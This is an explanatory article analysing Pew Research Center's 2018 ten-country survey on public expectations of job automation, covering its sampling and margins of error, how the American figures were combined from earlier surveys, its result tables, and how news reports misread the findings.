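# Pew Research Center's 2018 Ten-Country Survey on Job Automation

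## How the survey was put together, 2015 to 2018

*In Advanced and Emerging Economies Alike, Worries About Job Automation*, by Richard Wike and Bruce Stokes (2018), is a report on how people in ten countries expected automation to affect jobs. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, published it on September 13, 2018. The countries were Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Poland, South Africa and the United States. Pew asked how likely it was that "robots and computers" would take over much of the work that humans do, what would happen if they did, and who should make sure that workers have the right skills. Wike and Stokes mention artificial intelligence in their introduction, but the term does not appear in any of the questions.

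The questions were part of the spring 2018 round of the Global Attitudes Survey, Pew's regular poll of public opinion in many countries. worldregio's *The Pew Global Attitude Survey (PGAS)*, a guide by researchers who have combined the survey's yearly data into one series, traces it back to 2002. The survey's founders wanted to measure attitudes toward globalization and democracy, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001 they added terrorism and opinions of the United States. The list of countries changes from year to year, with 44 in 2002, 27 in 2018 and 14 in 2020.

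Wike and Stokes gave some economic figures, current in 2018, only as background to the poll. South Korea had more than 600 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, Japan more than 300 and the United States nearly 200. Manufacturing labor cost $49 an hour in Germany and $36 in the United States, compared with $4 an hour for a robot. The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, estimated that 14% of jobs in advanced economies could become susceptible to automation and that another 32% could change substantially. Pew did not ask South Koreans or Germans the automation questions, and the OECD estimated how many jobs machines could take over, while the poll asked people what they thought would happen.

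### The nine countries of 2018

For the 2018 automation poll, interviewers questioned 9,670 people in nine of the ten countries, by telephone or face to face. Wike and Stokes (2018), in *Methodology*, say that four firms directed the work (D3 Systems, Kantar Public UK, Kantar Public Korea and Langer Research Associates) and describe the samples as national. They refer readers to an online database for each country's sample size, interview mode, dates and margin of error, which are not in the report. According to worldregio, samples across the series usually include about 1,000 people, and interviews have generally been face to face in developing countries and by telephone in most developed ones.

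Japan is an exception because Pew gave it its own report. Interviewers spoke to 1,016 people there between May 24 and June 19 for *Despite Rising Economic Confidence Japanese See Best Days Behind Them* (2018). That leaves an average of about 1,080 people for each of the other eight countries.

Pew gives two dates for the start of fieldwork: April 30 in the PDF of the report and May 21 in the web version, Pew Research Center's *In Advanced and Emerging Economies Alike, Worries About Job Automation*. Both give August 10 as the last day. The later start is the credible one, because Pew Research Center's *Spring 2018 Survey Data* dates the entire 27-nation round from May 14 to August 12, which puts April 30 two weeks before the first interview in any country. A report on the image of the United States by Pew Research Center (2018), which uses 25 countries from the same round, also gives a later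 start for fieldwork, May 20. April 30 looks like an error that Pew corrected online but not in the PDF, and it doesn't affect any of the results.

### How precise the percentages are

A survey percentage comes with a margin of error, a range that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. Dividing 9,670 people equally among nine countries gives about 1,074 each. If Pew had drawn every one of them purely at random from the whole adult population, the margin at the usual 95% level of confidence would be

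1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,074) ≈ 0.030,

or about 3 percentage points either way. The 0.5 stands for an evenly split answer, which gives the widest margin, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence.

Real samples are less precise than this. Interviewers who go door to door usually work in a limited number of neighborhoods, and neighbors tend to resemble one another, so the tenth interview on a street adds less information than the first. Pollsters also weight the answers, counting some people more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, which further reduces precision. The design effect measures this loss, and the margin of error grows with its square root. The polling company Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* (2019) lists both figures by country. In Argentina in 2006, 1,000 interviews had a design effect of 1.12 and a margin of 3.3 points,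 while 981 interviews in Albania had a design effect of 1.61 and a margin of 4.0. Those samples come from another firm and another decade, but they suggest that the margins for Pew's nine countries were at least 3 points and that 3.5 or 4 would be unsurprising.

When two countries each have a margin of error of 3 points, the gap between them has a margin of about 4.2, so a difference of one or two points in a ranking is within the margin of error. Estimates for smaller groups within a country have larger margins. Wike and Stokes write, for example, that people aged 18 to 29 in Canada, Hungary, South Africa and Brazil were more likely than older people to expect automation. If a fifth of a national sample is in that age group, the group has about 215 people and a margin of almost 7 points before any design effect.

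### How the United States became the tenth country

The report's topline, the table that gives each question's exact wording and the share choosing each answer, has no rows for the United States. According to worldregio's count of countries, Pew did poll Americans in the spring 2018 round, but Wike and Stokes took their US figures on automation from three earlier surveys and do not explain why. They refer to "10 advanced and emerging economies polled", and the news story *Many populations fear big job loss from automation* (2018) also describes "a survey of 10 countries".

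The American figure for how likely automation is comes from the oldest of these surveys. *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith 2016) reports telephone interviews with 2,001 adults between June 10 and July 12, 2015, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. The simple formula would give 2.2, so the design effect is visible here too. Pew used the same question and the same four answers in 2018. In 2015, Americans with jobs had just answered questions about losing their own job, but the 2018 topline does not show what came immediately before the question.

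One result from those earlier questions has no counterpart in the nine countries. Of the 1,100 workers in the 2015 sample, 80% expected their own job or occupation to exist in its current form in 50 years (36% definitely, 44% probably), with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Yet 65% of all adults expected machines to be doing much of the work humans do by then. Aaron Smith, who wrote the report, told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that there was "a real disconnect" between what people foresaw in the abstract and for themselves.

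At large corporations, 63% of workers expected widespread automation and 79% expected their own job to last. Those shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of these workers must have expected both. The two views can be consistent, since machines could do much of the world's work and still leave many occupations in place. But answers to the general question need careful reading, because someone can say "yes" to it while expecting no change in their own working life. Wike and Stokes report no question about people's own jobs, so their data don't show whether Greeks or Brazilians also expected their own jobs to last.

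The American figures on the consequences of automation come from the survey behind Smith and Anderson's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), conducted from May 1 to 15, 2017. The 4,135 respondents belonged to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly recruited adults who fill in questionnaires online by themselves (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2017). The lead-in to the questions also differed. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2017), respondents read a short scenario in which advanced machines might do most human jobs, then said how realistic it seemed and how enthusiastic or worried it made them, before judging six possible consequences.

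The American figures on responsibility for workers' skills come from Pew Research Center's *The State of American Jobs*, for which interviewers telephoned 5,006 adults between May 25 and June 29, 2016. The full sample has a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. However, each respondent judged only three of six possible actors, according to the study's topline, Pew Research Center's *Future of Work Survey* (2016). One random half of the sample judged individuals, the federal government and the public school system, and the other half judged state governments, employers, and colleges and universities. Each American figure therefore rests on about 2,500 people, with a margin of error nearer 2 points. In 2018 every respondent judged all four actors on a shorter list.

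The wording changed as well, in some places by a word or two and in others by enough to make a different question.

| Subject | Nine countries, 2018 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within 50 years | Machines will do "much of the work" | Same (2015) |
| Premise of the consequences questions | Machines able to do "much of the work" | Machines able to perform "most of the jobs" (2017) |
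| Inequality | "Much worse than it is today" | Same |
| Finding work | "Ordinary people would have a hard time finding jobs" | Not asked; the nearest item was a hard time finding "things to do with their lives" |
| Efficiency | "The economy" | "The economy as a whole" |
| New jobs | "There would be new, better-paying jobs" | "The economy would create many new, better-paying jobs for humans" |
| Skills to be successful | "In the future" | "In today's economy" (2016) |
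| Government | "The government" | "The federal government", with state governments as a separate item |
| Schools | "Schools" | "The public K through 12 education system" |

### Which American comparisons hold up

Pew disclosed much of this. Its notes under the charts include the date of each American survey, the lack of a US figure for a hard time finding jobs, and differences in wording. In a footnote, Pew warns that American opinion on the likelihood of automation could have changed since 2015. But the notes quote the American item on new jobs without the word "many", and they omit the change from "much of the work" to "most of the jobs", the move to a web questionnaire and the scenario that came before it. Readers could find these details only by following the links to the older reports.

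Answers to the likelihood question are the most comparable between 2015 and 2018, because interviewers asked it aloud with identical wording in both years. The American figure of 65% is 26 points below the Greek one, and three years of changing opinion would hardly account for that. They could account for the one-point gap between the United States and Hungary, at 66%. Wike and Stokes write that Americans were "somewhat less likely than others" to expect automation, which is fair for most of the other countries but not for Hungary.

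People who gave no answer complicate comparisons between the United States and the other nine countries on the questions about automation's consequences. The American web form offered "yes, likely" and "no, not likely", and almost nobody skipped an item. In the other nine countries, interviewers recorded people who did not know or refused to answer, who made up 29% of Italians on the question of whether automation would make the economy more efficient. In the published figures, 43% of Americans and 33% of Italians expected it to do so. Among people who gave an answer, the shares are 43% and 46%. Removing non-answers is only a rough adjustment, since nobody knows what the undecided Italians would have chosen if pressed, but it shows that the 10-point gap may reflect the survey method more than a difference in opinion.

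The American item on inequality matches the 2018 one word for word, apart from the stronger premise. It is safe to conclude that a large majority of Americans expected automation to widen the gap between rich and poor, as majorities did elsewhere, but not to assign them an exact place in the ranking. The item on new jobs is less comparable. Somebody who expects a few good new jobs can agree with the 2018 statement and reject the American one, so the word "many" probably lowers the US share and could partly explain why the report pairs Americans with Italians as the least hopeful. There is no comparable American figure for whether ordinary people would struggle to find jobs. The 64% who thought people would struggle to find things to do with their lives were answering a question about purpose and idleness, which a person with a secure income might face too.

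The finding on government deserves the most caution. Wike and Stokes write that the United States was the only country where fewer than half the public gave the government a lot of responsibility for preparing the workforce. But Pew asked only half the American sample about the federal government, and 35% gave it a lot of responsibility. It asked the other half about state governments, which pay for much of American schooling, and 40% gave them a lot. Because no one was asked about both, the share of Americans who would have given a lot of responsibility to at least one could be anywhere from 40% to 75%. The US may still be the only one of the ten countries below half, but these data are not enough to establish that. The American figures for individuals and employers are easier to use, since Pew named those two actors in the same way in both years and the questions differ only in that the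 earlier one asked about today's economy and the later one about the future.

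## What people in 2018 expected automation to do

Interviewers first asked people how likely it was that, within 50 years, robots and computers would do "much of the work currently done by humans". In all ten countries, most people thought this would definitely or probably happen. Wike and Stokes give the full answers for nine countries, and the American figures come from Smith's 2015 survey.

| % | Definitely will | Probably will | Total | Probably will not | Definitely will not | Don't know or refused |
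|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 52 | 39 | 91 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Japan | 28 | 61 | 89 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 32 | 52 | 84 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Argentina | 40 | 42 | 82 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Poland | 24 | 55 | 79 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Brazil | 18 | 61 | 79 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| South Africa | 45 | 28 | 73 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Italy | 26 | 47 | 73 | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| Hungary | 18 | 48 | 66 | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| United States (2015) | 15 | 50 | 65 | 25 | 7 | 3 |

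The median total for the nine countries surveyed in 2018 is 79%. This median gives each country equal weight, even though Brazil has about 20 times as many people as Greece.

Most people who expected automation were not certain of it. Greece and South Africa were the only countries where more people answered "definitely" than "probably". In both South Africa and Italy, 73% expected machines to do much of the work within the next half-century. In South Africa, 45% were certain that this would happen and 14% were certain that it would not, the largest such share in any of the ten countries. In Italy, the figures were 26% and 4%, and 11% gave no answer. In total, 59% of South Africans were certain either way, compared with 30% of Italians and 22% of Americans. Some of this difference may come from a habit of answering in absolute terms, which one question can't separate from real conviction.

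The question does not mention job losses, so people who expected machines to do much of today's work may also have expected humans to move on to other work. In Canada, 84% expected machines to do much of the work, and 47% thought new, better-paying jobs would follow if machines could do it, so at least 31% of Canadians held both views.

The news agency Agence France-Presse missed this distinction. Its story, *Many populations fear big job loss from automation*, said that large majorities in all ten countries thought automation would "definitely" or "probably" lead to "significant job losses", with the United States lowest at 65%. But 65% is the share of Americans who expected machines to do much of the work. Pew's heading for these results, "Most see robots and computers displacing human jobs", may have encouraged the mistake.

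### What would follow if machines could do the work

Interviewers then asked people to suppose that robots and computers could do much of the work humans do, and to say whether each of four things was likely or not likely to happen in their country as a result. Each cell below gives the percentages for likely, not likely, and don't know or refused. The American figures come from Smith and Anderson's 2017 web survey, which used a stronger premise and partly different wording.

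| Likely / not likely / no answer | Ordinary people have a hard time finding jobs | Inequality much worse than today | Economy much more efficient | New, better-paying jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 91 / 7 / 2 | 87 / 8 / 5 | 37 / 48 / 15 | 28 / 66 / 7 |
| Argentina | 89 / 8 / 2 | 86 / 10 / 4 | 37 / 52 / 12 | 28 / 63 / 8 |
| Brazil | 83 / 15 / 2 | 80 / 16 / 3 | 47 / 46 / 7 | 37 / 58 / 5 |
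| South Africa | 81 / 18 / 1 | 77 / 20 / 2 | 45 / 50 / 5 | 27 / 69 / 3 |
| Canada | 80 / 19 / 1 | 79 / 19 / 3 | 45 / 50 / 4 | 47 / 51 / 3 |
| Italy | 75 / 16 / 9 | 63 / 20 / 17 | 33 / 39 / 29 | 24 / 60 / 15 |
| Poland | 75 / 14 / 11 | 67 / 15 / 18 | 61 / 20 / 19 | 37 / 44 / 20 |
| Hungary | 74 / 19 / 6 | 70 / 20 / 9 | 52 / 32 / 16 | 32 / 54 / 15 |
| Japan | 74 / 23 / 3 | 83 / 13 / 4 | 74 / 21 / 5 | 35 / 58 / 6 |
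| Median "likely", nine countries | 80 | 79 | 45 | 32 |
| United States (2017) | Not asked | 76 / 23 / 1 | 43 / 56 / 1 | 25 / 75 / 1 |

People expected automation to do harm much more often than good. Wike and Stokes call finding a job the public's "greatest concern", but the median shares who expected jobs to be harder to find and inequality to worsen are only a point apart. In Japan, more people expected worse inequality than expected trouble finding jobs, by 9 points. The widest gaps in the other direction are in Italy (12 points) and Poland (8 points), but much of each gap is due to more people having no opinion on inequality. The shares who thought each harm was unlikely differ by only 4 points in Italy and 1 in Poland.

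Many people expected automation to bring both harm and benefits. In Japan, 83% thought it would make inequality much worse and 74% thought it would make the economy much more efficient, so at least 57% expected both.

Two news stories applied the jobs result to the United States, where Pew had not asked the question. AFP wrote that large majorities in all ten countries thought people would have a hard time finding work. WTOP's *Countries Record Varying Levels of Fear Over Automation, Study Finds*, a reprinted US News story, gave the share as at least three in four "in all countries", which is also slightly too high for Japan and Hungary, both at 74%. Wike and Stokes write of large majorities "in each nation surveyed", which is correct for the nine countries where the question was asked but easy to read as all ten.

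### Does this amount to worry?

All four questions are conditional. They ask what would follow if robots did much of the work, whether or not the respondent expects that to happen. This keeps disagreement about the consequences separate from disagreement about the likelihood. A Hungarian who thinks robots will never do much of the work can still judge how they would affect inequality.

The question about jobs was conditional, so people could answer that trouble finding work was likely if machines could do much of the work without expecting either to happen. Some of the 74% of Hungarians who gave that answer may have expected neither. Pew has not published the share who both expected machines to do much of the work and thought trouble finding jobs would follow, but the totals for the two questions set limits on it. In Hungary, 66% expected machines to do much of the work, so between 40% and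 66% gave both answers. The lower limit is 82% in Greece, 71% in Argentina, 64% in Canada, 63% in Japan, 62% in Brazil and 54% in both Poland and South Africa, so a majority in each of those seven countries must have given both answers. A majority may also have done so in Italy (at least 48%) and Hungary, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

None of the 2018 questions on automation asked how people felt, although Wike and Stokes put "worries" in their title and write that publics are "more worried than hopeful". Even people who gave both answers may not have been worried. They could think ordinary people were likely to struggle to find work but give it little thought, because it was decades away or they would have retired by then.

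In Smith and Anderson's American survey, people's expectations were more negative than their feelings. Although 76% expected much worse inequality, only 25% were very worried about machines doing most human work. In total, 72% were worried to some degree and 33% were enthusiastic. Some people were both. Among those who had heard a lot about the idea, 76% were worried and 47% were enthusiastic, so at least 23% must have been both.

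In the same survey, 30% of American workers thought it at least somewhat likely that machines would mostly do their own jobs within their lifetimes, including 7% who thought it very likely. When Smith asked workers two years earlier about possible reasons for losing their current jobs, 11% were at least somewhat concerned about machines or computer programs replacing workers, compared with 26% for a badly managed employer and 22% for a shrinking industry. The 2018 question asked about "ordinary people", and it is unclear whether respondents included themselves.

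"Worries" is a fair description of Americans' views because Pew asked them directly about worry. For the other nine countries, it is a reasonable inference from how many people thought harm was likely, but the data don't show how strong the worry was.

### Doubt and uncertainty about the benefits

Wike and Stokes find "widespread skepticism" about the economic benefits of automation. In line with this, more people in every country said new jobs were "not likely" than said they were "likely". A majority said "not likely" everywhere except Poland, where 44% did.

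Opinion on efficiency was much closer to an even split, with nine-country medians of 45% for "likely" and 46% for "not likely". The question was whether the economy would be "much more efficient", so a person who expected a modest gain could reasonably say no.

Many others had no opinion. In Italy, 29% gave no answer and only 39% rejected the idea. At least 15% also gave no answer in Poland, Hungary and Greece. Leaving out people who gave no answer, the same rough adjustment that closed the gap between Italians and Americans, changes the order of the countries. Argentina then replaces Italy as the country with the lowest "likely" share, at about 42%. Poland is 13 points behind Japan in the published figures, but comes within 3 points after the adjustment (75% in Poland and 78% in Japan).

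Italians, Poles and Hungarians gave the most non-answers on all five questions about automation. They may have been less sure about the subject, or interviewers in those countries may have accepted "don't know" more readily.

In seven countries, fewer than half of respondents said greater efficiency was "likely". But "not likely" passed 50% only in Argentina and the United States, and stood at exactly 50% in Canada and South Africa. AFP wrote that majorities in seven countries were skeptical about efficiency, counting everyone who had not said "likely" as a doubter, and the Taipei Times (2018) reprinted the passage. Bruce Stokes told AFP that the positive argument for automation "is not resonating" with the public. The results on better jobs support him, but on efficiency the public was divided and, in several countries, undecided.

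### Advanced and emerging economies

The report's title refers to worries in advanced and emerging economies "alike", but its text doesn't list the countries in each group. A companion report from the same survey round, Pew Research Center's *A Decade After the Financial Crisis, Economic Confidence Rebounds in Many Countries* (2018), classes Poland as advanced and Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, the Philippines and Tunisia as emerging. Bloomberg's *From U.S. to Germany, Economic Times Seen as Good But Fleeting* counts nine emerging economies in that report. Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa seem the most likely other three, which would put Argentina among the advanced economies.

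If so, the emerging countries in the comparison are Brazil and South Africa. On each of the five questions, both fall within the range of the other eight countries. For example, 81% in South Africa and 83% in Brazil expected people to have a hard time finding jobs, while the other eight range from 74% in Japan and Hungary to 91% in Greece. The shares expecting a more efficient economy were 45% and 47% in the two countries, between Italy's 33% and Japan's 74%. Argentina's figures also lie between the extremes on every question, so counting it as emerging would not change the result.

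The word "alike" is therefore accurate for these countries, where the large differences were among the rich countries. But two or three countries are a small sample of emerging economies. Pew polled India, Indonesia and Kenya in the same round, but the automation topline has no figures for them. By 2026, surveys did find a contrast between richer and middle-income countries.

### Differences by age, sex and education

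Wike and Stokes found few large differences between groups on whether automation would happen. Young adults in four countries were more likely to expect it, as were more educated people in South Africa and Brazil. In the United States, Smith found that younger and more educated people were more likely to doubt it. Among Americans under 50, 35% thought widespread automation unlikely, compared with 27% of those 50 and over. Among college graduates, 37% thought so, compared with 28% of people who had never attended college.

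Expectations about the benefits differed more by sex and education. Women were more doubtful than men that automation would improve efficiency in Canada, Japan, Argentina and Brazil, and that it would create better-paying jobs in Canada, Japan and Brazil. People without a college education were more doubtful about efficiency in Greece, Italy and Japan, and about better-paying jobs in Canada, Greece and Japan. Canadians aged 50 and over were also more doubtful about efficiency.

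In Japan, South Africa and Brazil, people with more education were especially likely to expect automation to worsen inequality. In Japan, they were also more hopeful that it would improve efficiency and create new jobs. Young adults in Japan and Brazil were more likely than older adults to think automation would make jobs hard to find.

Pew classed people as "more educated" if they had at least a secondary education in Brazil and South Africa, or education beyond secondary in the other seven countries.

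Wike and Stokes give no percentages for these gaps, and some may be due to chance. Five questions, nine countries and three traits allow 135 comparisons, and at the usual 95% level about seven would look significant even if the groups did not differ. The report mentions 25 gaps, too many for chance to explain them all, and the recurring pattern among women is more convincing than any single result. None of the 25 is in Poland.

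### Hopes for better jobs and views of the economy

In most of the countries, people who thought the national economy was doing well were more likely to expect automation to bring new, better-paying jobs. In Argentina, for example, 42% of those who said the economy was in good shape expected such jobs, compared with 26% of those who rated it poorly.

In Argentina as a whole the figure was 28%, very close to the second group, so few Argentines can have rated the economy well. If *g* is the share who did, and everyone else rated it poorly, then

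42*g* + 26(1 − *g*) = 28,

which gives *g* = 2 ÷ 16, or 12.5%. Because Pew rounded all three percentages, the true value could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. The economic topline published by Pew Research Center confirms this: 3% of Argentines called the economic situation very good and 14% somewhat good, 17% in all.

If Argentina's sample was of average size, the 42% of people who rated the economy well and expected better jobs comes from a group of about 180, with a margin of error of about 7 points before any design effect. The 16-point gap is then probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 8 to 24 points. Views of the economy also explain little of the country's pessimism, because 58% of those who rated the economy well still did not expect better jobs.

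This link does not show that a good economy makes people hopeful about automation. Pew asked both questions once, in the same interview, and a generally cheerful person may answer both favorably. The companion report shows some sign of this. In 26 of 27 countries, people who rated the present economy badly were also likely to think average people had been better off 20 years earlier. Income could matter too, since people with secure, well-paid work have reason to be positive about both the economy and new technology. Politics could also matter, if government supporters rate the economy more highly and are more hopeful about the future.

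Countries where more people rated the economy well also tended to be more hopeful that automation would bring better jobs, but this pattern was looser. Canadians were the most hopeful of the nine (47%), and 63% of them rated their economy well. Italians were the least hopeful (24%), and only 15% rated theirs well. But Brazilians and Poles were equally hopeful (37%), although just 9% of Brazilians thought their economy was in good shape, compared with 69% of Poles. In the spring of 2017, 58% of Americans rated their economy well, but only 25% expected many new, better-paying jobs.

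The US News story that WTOP reprinted went further and tied people's *fears* about technology "in large part" to the current economy. Stokes suggested more cautiously in the story that people in Greece and South Africa, where unemployment had been high, might see automation as "just one more thing" keeping them out of work. That may be true of those two countries, but Canadians, most of whom were satisfied with their economy, were slightly more likely than Italians to think automation would make jobs hard to find (80% to 75%).

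## Who people in 2018 thought should prepare workers

Interviewers also asked how much responsibility individuals, the government, schools and employers should each have for making sure that the country's workforce "has the right skills and education to be successful in the future". People could answer a lot, some, only a little or none. Wike and Stokes treat the answers as views on who should deal with the effects of automation, but the question does not mention machines. Many respondents probably had robots in mind, since the question follows the five automation questions in Pew's numbering, but others may have been expressing a general belief in education.

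The table gives the share who answered "a lot". The American figures come from Pew's 2016 survey, which used somewhat different wording.

| % answering "a lot" | Government | Schools | Individuals | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 79 | 79 | 72 | 67 |
| South Africa | 77 | 76 | 65 | 62 |
| Brazil | 74 | 73 | 71 | 66 |
| Greece | 73 | 69 | 61 | 48 |
| Italy | 72 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| Hungary | 67 | 65 | 64 | 56 |
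| Japan | 63 | 37 | 39 | 42 |
| Canada | 57 | 65 | 67 | 50 |
| Poland | 53 | 61 | 61 | 46 |
| Median, nine countries | 72 | 65 | 64 | 55 |
| United States (2016) | 35 | 60 | 72 | 49 |

The government was the most common answer, or tied for it, in seven countries. It tied with schools in Argentina and led by only one or two points in South Africa, Brazil and Hungary, but by 10 points in Italy and 21 in Japan. Individuals came first in Canada, just ahead of schools, and in the United States, where they led by 12 points. In Poland, schools and individuals tied for first.

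Employers ranked last in responsibility for preparing workers in every country except Japan, where they ranked second, and the United States, where the federal government ranked last. Even so, majorities in five countries said employers should have a lot of responsibility.

Among Americans, 35% said the federal government had a lot of responsibility for preparing workers, and another 34% said it had some. Colleges and universities were not on the 2018 list, but 52% of Americans said they had a lot of responsibility. According to Pew Research Center's *Key findings about the American workforce and the changing job market*, Republicans were especially likely to emphasize individuals, while Democrats were more likely to name public schools, colleges and the government.

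### Japan and the answer scale

Wike and Stokes call Japan "an outlier" because only 39% there said individuals should have a lot of responsibility for preparing workers. Japan was also the only country without a majority saying the same of schools, and its share was 23 points below the next lowest, the United States. Japan looks much less unusual in the other answers. Each cell below gives the percentages who answered some, only a little, none, and don't know or refused.

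| Some / only a little / none / no answer | Government | Schools | Individuals | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 8 / 4 / 7 / 3 | 10 / 6 / 2 / 2 | 12 / 7 / 5 / 3 | 18 / 6 / 7 / 3 |
| South Africa | 11 / 7 / 4 / 1 | 14 / 6 / 2 / 1 | 19 / 10 / 5 / 1 | 23 / 9 / 4 / 2 |
| Brazil | 7 / 5 / 12 / 2 | 13 / 8 / 5 / 2 | 11 / 9 / 6 / 3 | 15 / 9 / 7 / 2 |
| Greece | 23 / 3 / 1 / 1 | 23 / 5 / 1 / 1 | 33 / 5 / 1 / 0 | 36 / 12 / 3 / 1 |
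| Italy | 16 / 5 / 2 / 4 | 24 / 7 / 2 / 5 | 26 / 8 / 2 / 5 | 29 / 10 / 2 / 5 |
| Hungary | 18 / 8 / 4 / 3 | 23 / 7 / 3 / 3 | 24 / 7 / 2 / 3 | 28 / 9 / 3 / 4 |
| Japan | 31 / 3 / 1 / 2 | 51 / 8 / 2 / 1 | 50 / 7 / 1 / 3 | 50 / 5 / 2 / 1 |
| Canada | 34 / 6 / 2 / 1 | 31 / 3 / 1 / 0 | 27 / 5 / 0 / 1 | 43 / 5 / 2 / 1 |
| Poland | 32 / 6 / 2 / 7 | 26 / 5 / 2 / 6 | 27 / 5 / 2 / 5 | 38 / 8 / 2 / 6 |
| United States (2016) | 34 / 18 / 11 / 1 | 28 / 7 / 3 / 2 | 22 / 3 / 1 / 1 | 39 / 8 / 3 / 1 |

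If "some" responsibility is counted along with "a lot", Japan is at 88% for schools and Argentina at 89%, while for individuals Japan is ahead, 89% to 84%. For all four actors, Brazil was in the top three on "a lot" but is last or joint last of the nine countries on the combined figure, because more Brazilians answered "only a little" or "none". Twelve percent of Brazilians thought the government should have no responsibility, about the same as the 11% of Americans who thought so of the federal government.

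Japanese respondents may have wanted less from schools than Argentines did, or they may have been more reluctant to choose the strongest answer. Survey researchers call this kind of reluctance a response style. It can lead people with the same opinion to give different answers, and if it is more common in one country than another, it can look like a national difference in opinion.

In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) reanalyzed a 45-country survey that had found experiences of love growing more intense with economic development up to a point and then less so. After they allowed for differences in how readily people chose the ends of the scale, the evidence for that curve was no longer convincing.

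Several studies have found that Japanese respondents tend to avoid extreme answers. Wierzbiński and Kuźmińska (2016), in *Comparability Problems of International Survey Data*, compared Japanese and Italians on six sets of questions. The Japanese gave fewer extreme answers in four sets, more in one, and about the same number in the other. In a set of 20 items that asked people which of two characters they resembled, Italians gave an average of 9.6 extreme answers and Japanese 5.8. Both groups answered those items online, so a difference in interview method can't explain the gap. But the set with no clear difference, on confidence in parliament, business, courts and schools, is closer to Pew's subject.

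Research Live's *Lost in translation*, a market research trade article, reports that Brazilians and Mexicans were the most likely to give extreme answers and that Japanese people were significantly less likely to do so. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) also found that Japanese participants gave less extreme answers than those from Argentina and Italy, although they were rating music.

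Pew's data only partly fit this explanation. If Japanese respondents were avoiding "a lot", they should have avoided it for every actor, but 63% chose it for the government, more than in Canada or Poland. When asked how likely automation was, 29% of Japanese respondents chose one of the two "definitely" answers, close to the 28% of Brazilians who did. Japanese people answered "don't know" more often than Italians in five of Wierzbiński and Kuźmińska's six sets but less often in Pew's responsibility questions, so answering habits evidently vary between questionnaires.

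One common correction for response style compares each person's answers with that person's own average. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues list it among four standard methods in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*. Pew's published totals allow only a rough version, using country averages. Across the four actors, the average share answering "a lot" was 45% in Japan, 74% in Argentina and 54% in the United States. The share for the government was 18 points above the country's average in Japan, 5 above it in Argentina and 19 below it in the United States. The share for schools was 8 points below the average in Japan and 5 above it in Argentina.

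This adjustment also removes any real difference in how much responsibility people wanted to assign overall, so it can't show for certain how Japan compares with Argentina. But it does suggest that the 42-point gap between the two countries on schools exaggerates the difference in opinion. The ranking of the actors within Japan is more reliable, and the government led the runner-up by a wider margin in Japan than in any other country where it came first.

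### Skills, incomes and limits on machines

Respondents rated each actor separately, so they could give a lot of responsibility to all four, and many must have given it to more than one. In Argentina, for example, at least 51% gave a lot of responsibility to both the government and individuals. Respondents did not have to say who should pay, or whether they would accept higher taxes for better training.

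The question also covered only skills and education. A person who expects machines to leave too few jobs might see little use in retraining and prefer income support, guaranteed work or limits on automation. Pew did not ask about these in the nine countries, but Smith and Anderson did in their 2017 American survey. They asked whether respondents would favor four policies if machines could do most human jobs. In the table, each party includes independents who lean toward it.

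| % of Americans, 2017 | Favor | Oppose | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly limiting machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs | 85 | 14 | 85 | 86 |
| Letting customers pay extra to deal with a human | 62 | 37 | 63 | 61 |
| A federal guaranteed income that covers basic needs | 60 | 39 | 77 | 38 |
| A national service program that pays people for tasks machines could do faster or cheaper | 58 | 41 | 66 | 46 |

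The parties disagreed about government programs but hardly at all about restricting machines. Support for the programs also varied by education. Among people with a high school diploma or less, 69% favored the national service program, compared with 45% of college graduates, and 65% favored the guaranteed income, compared with 52% of college graduates.

Respondents also chose between opposing statements on two further questions. On the first, 50% thought the government would be obliged to take care of displaced workers, even if that meant raising taxes substantially, and 49% thought individuals would have to look after their own finances. Democrats chose the government by 65% to 34%, and Republicans chose individuals by 68% to 30%.

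That near-even split differs greatly from the 2016 answers on skills, when twice as many Americans gave a lot of responsibility to individuals as to the federal government. The later question assumed that machines could do most jobs, and it was about supporting people who had lost work, not training them. The 35% figure therefore does not necessarily show general opposition to government help. Many Americans may think workers should keep their own skills up to date but that the government should help if there is no work.

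On the second choice, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper, while 41% thought businesses would be justified in replacing people if they got better work at lower cost. The parties were close on this question, with 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in favor of limits. The educational divide was larger, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans would favor policies to limit job and wage losses*: 70% of people with a high school diploma or less wanted limits, compared with 59% of those with some college experience and 41% of college graduates.

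Support for restricting machines depended heavily on how Pew asked the question. In the United States, 85% favored the severe limit of keeping machines mostly to dangerous or unhealthy work. Yet at least 26% must have favored that limit and also thought businesses would be justified in replacing workers with better and cheaper machines. Some may have liked the idea of machines doing dangerous work without thinking about all the jobs the policy would put off limits. The question about a guaranteed income had a similar weakness. It did not mention taxes, so the 60% support for the idea is not evidence that people would have paid for it.

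These results are for Americans only, so they don't show whether the 79% of Argentines who said their government has a lot of responsibility for workers' skills would also want it to provide a guaranteed income or restrict the use of robots.

### Labor-market spending

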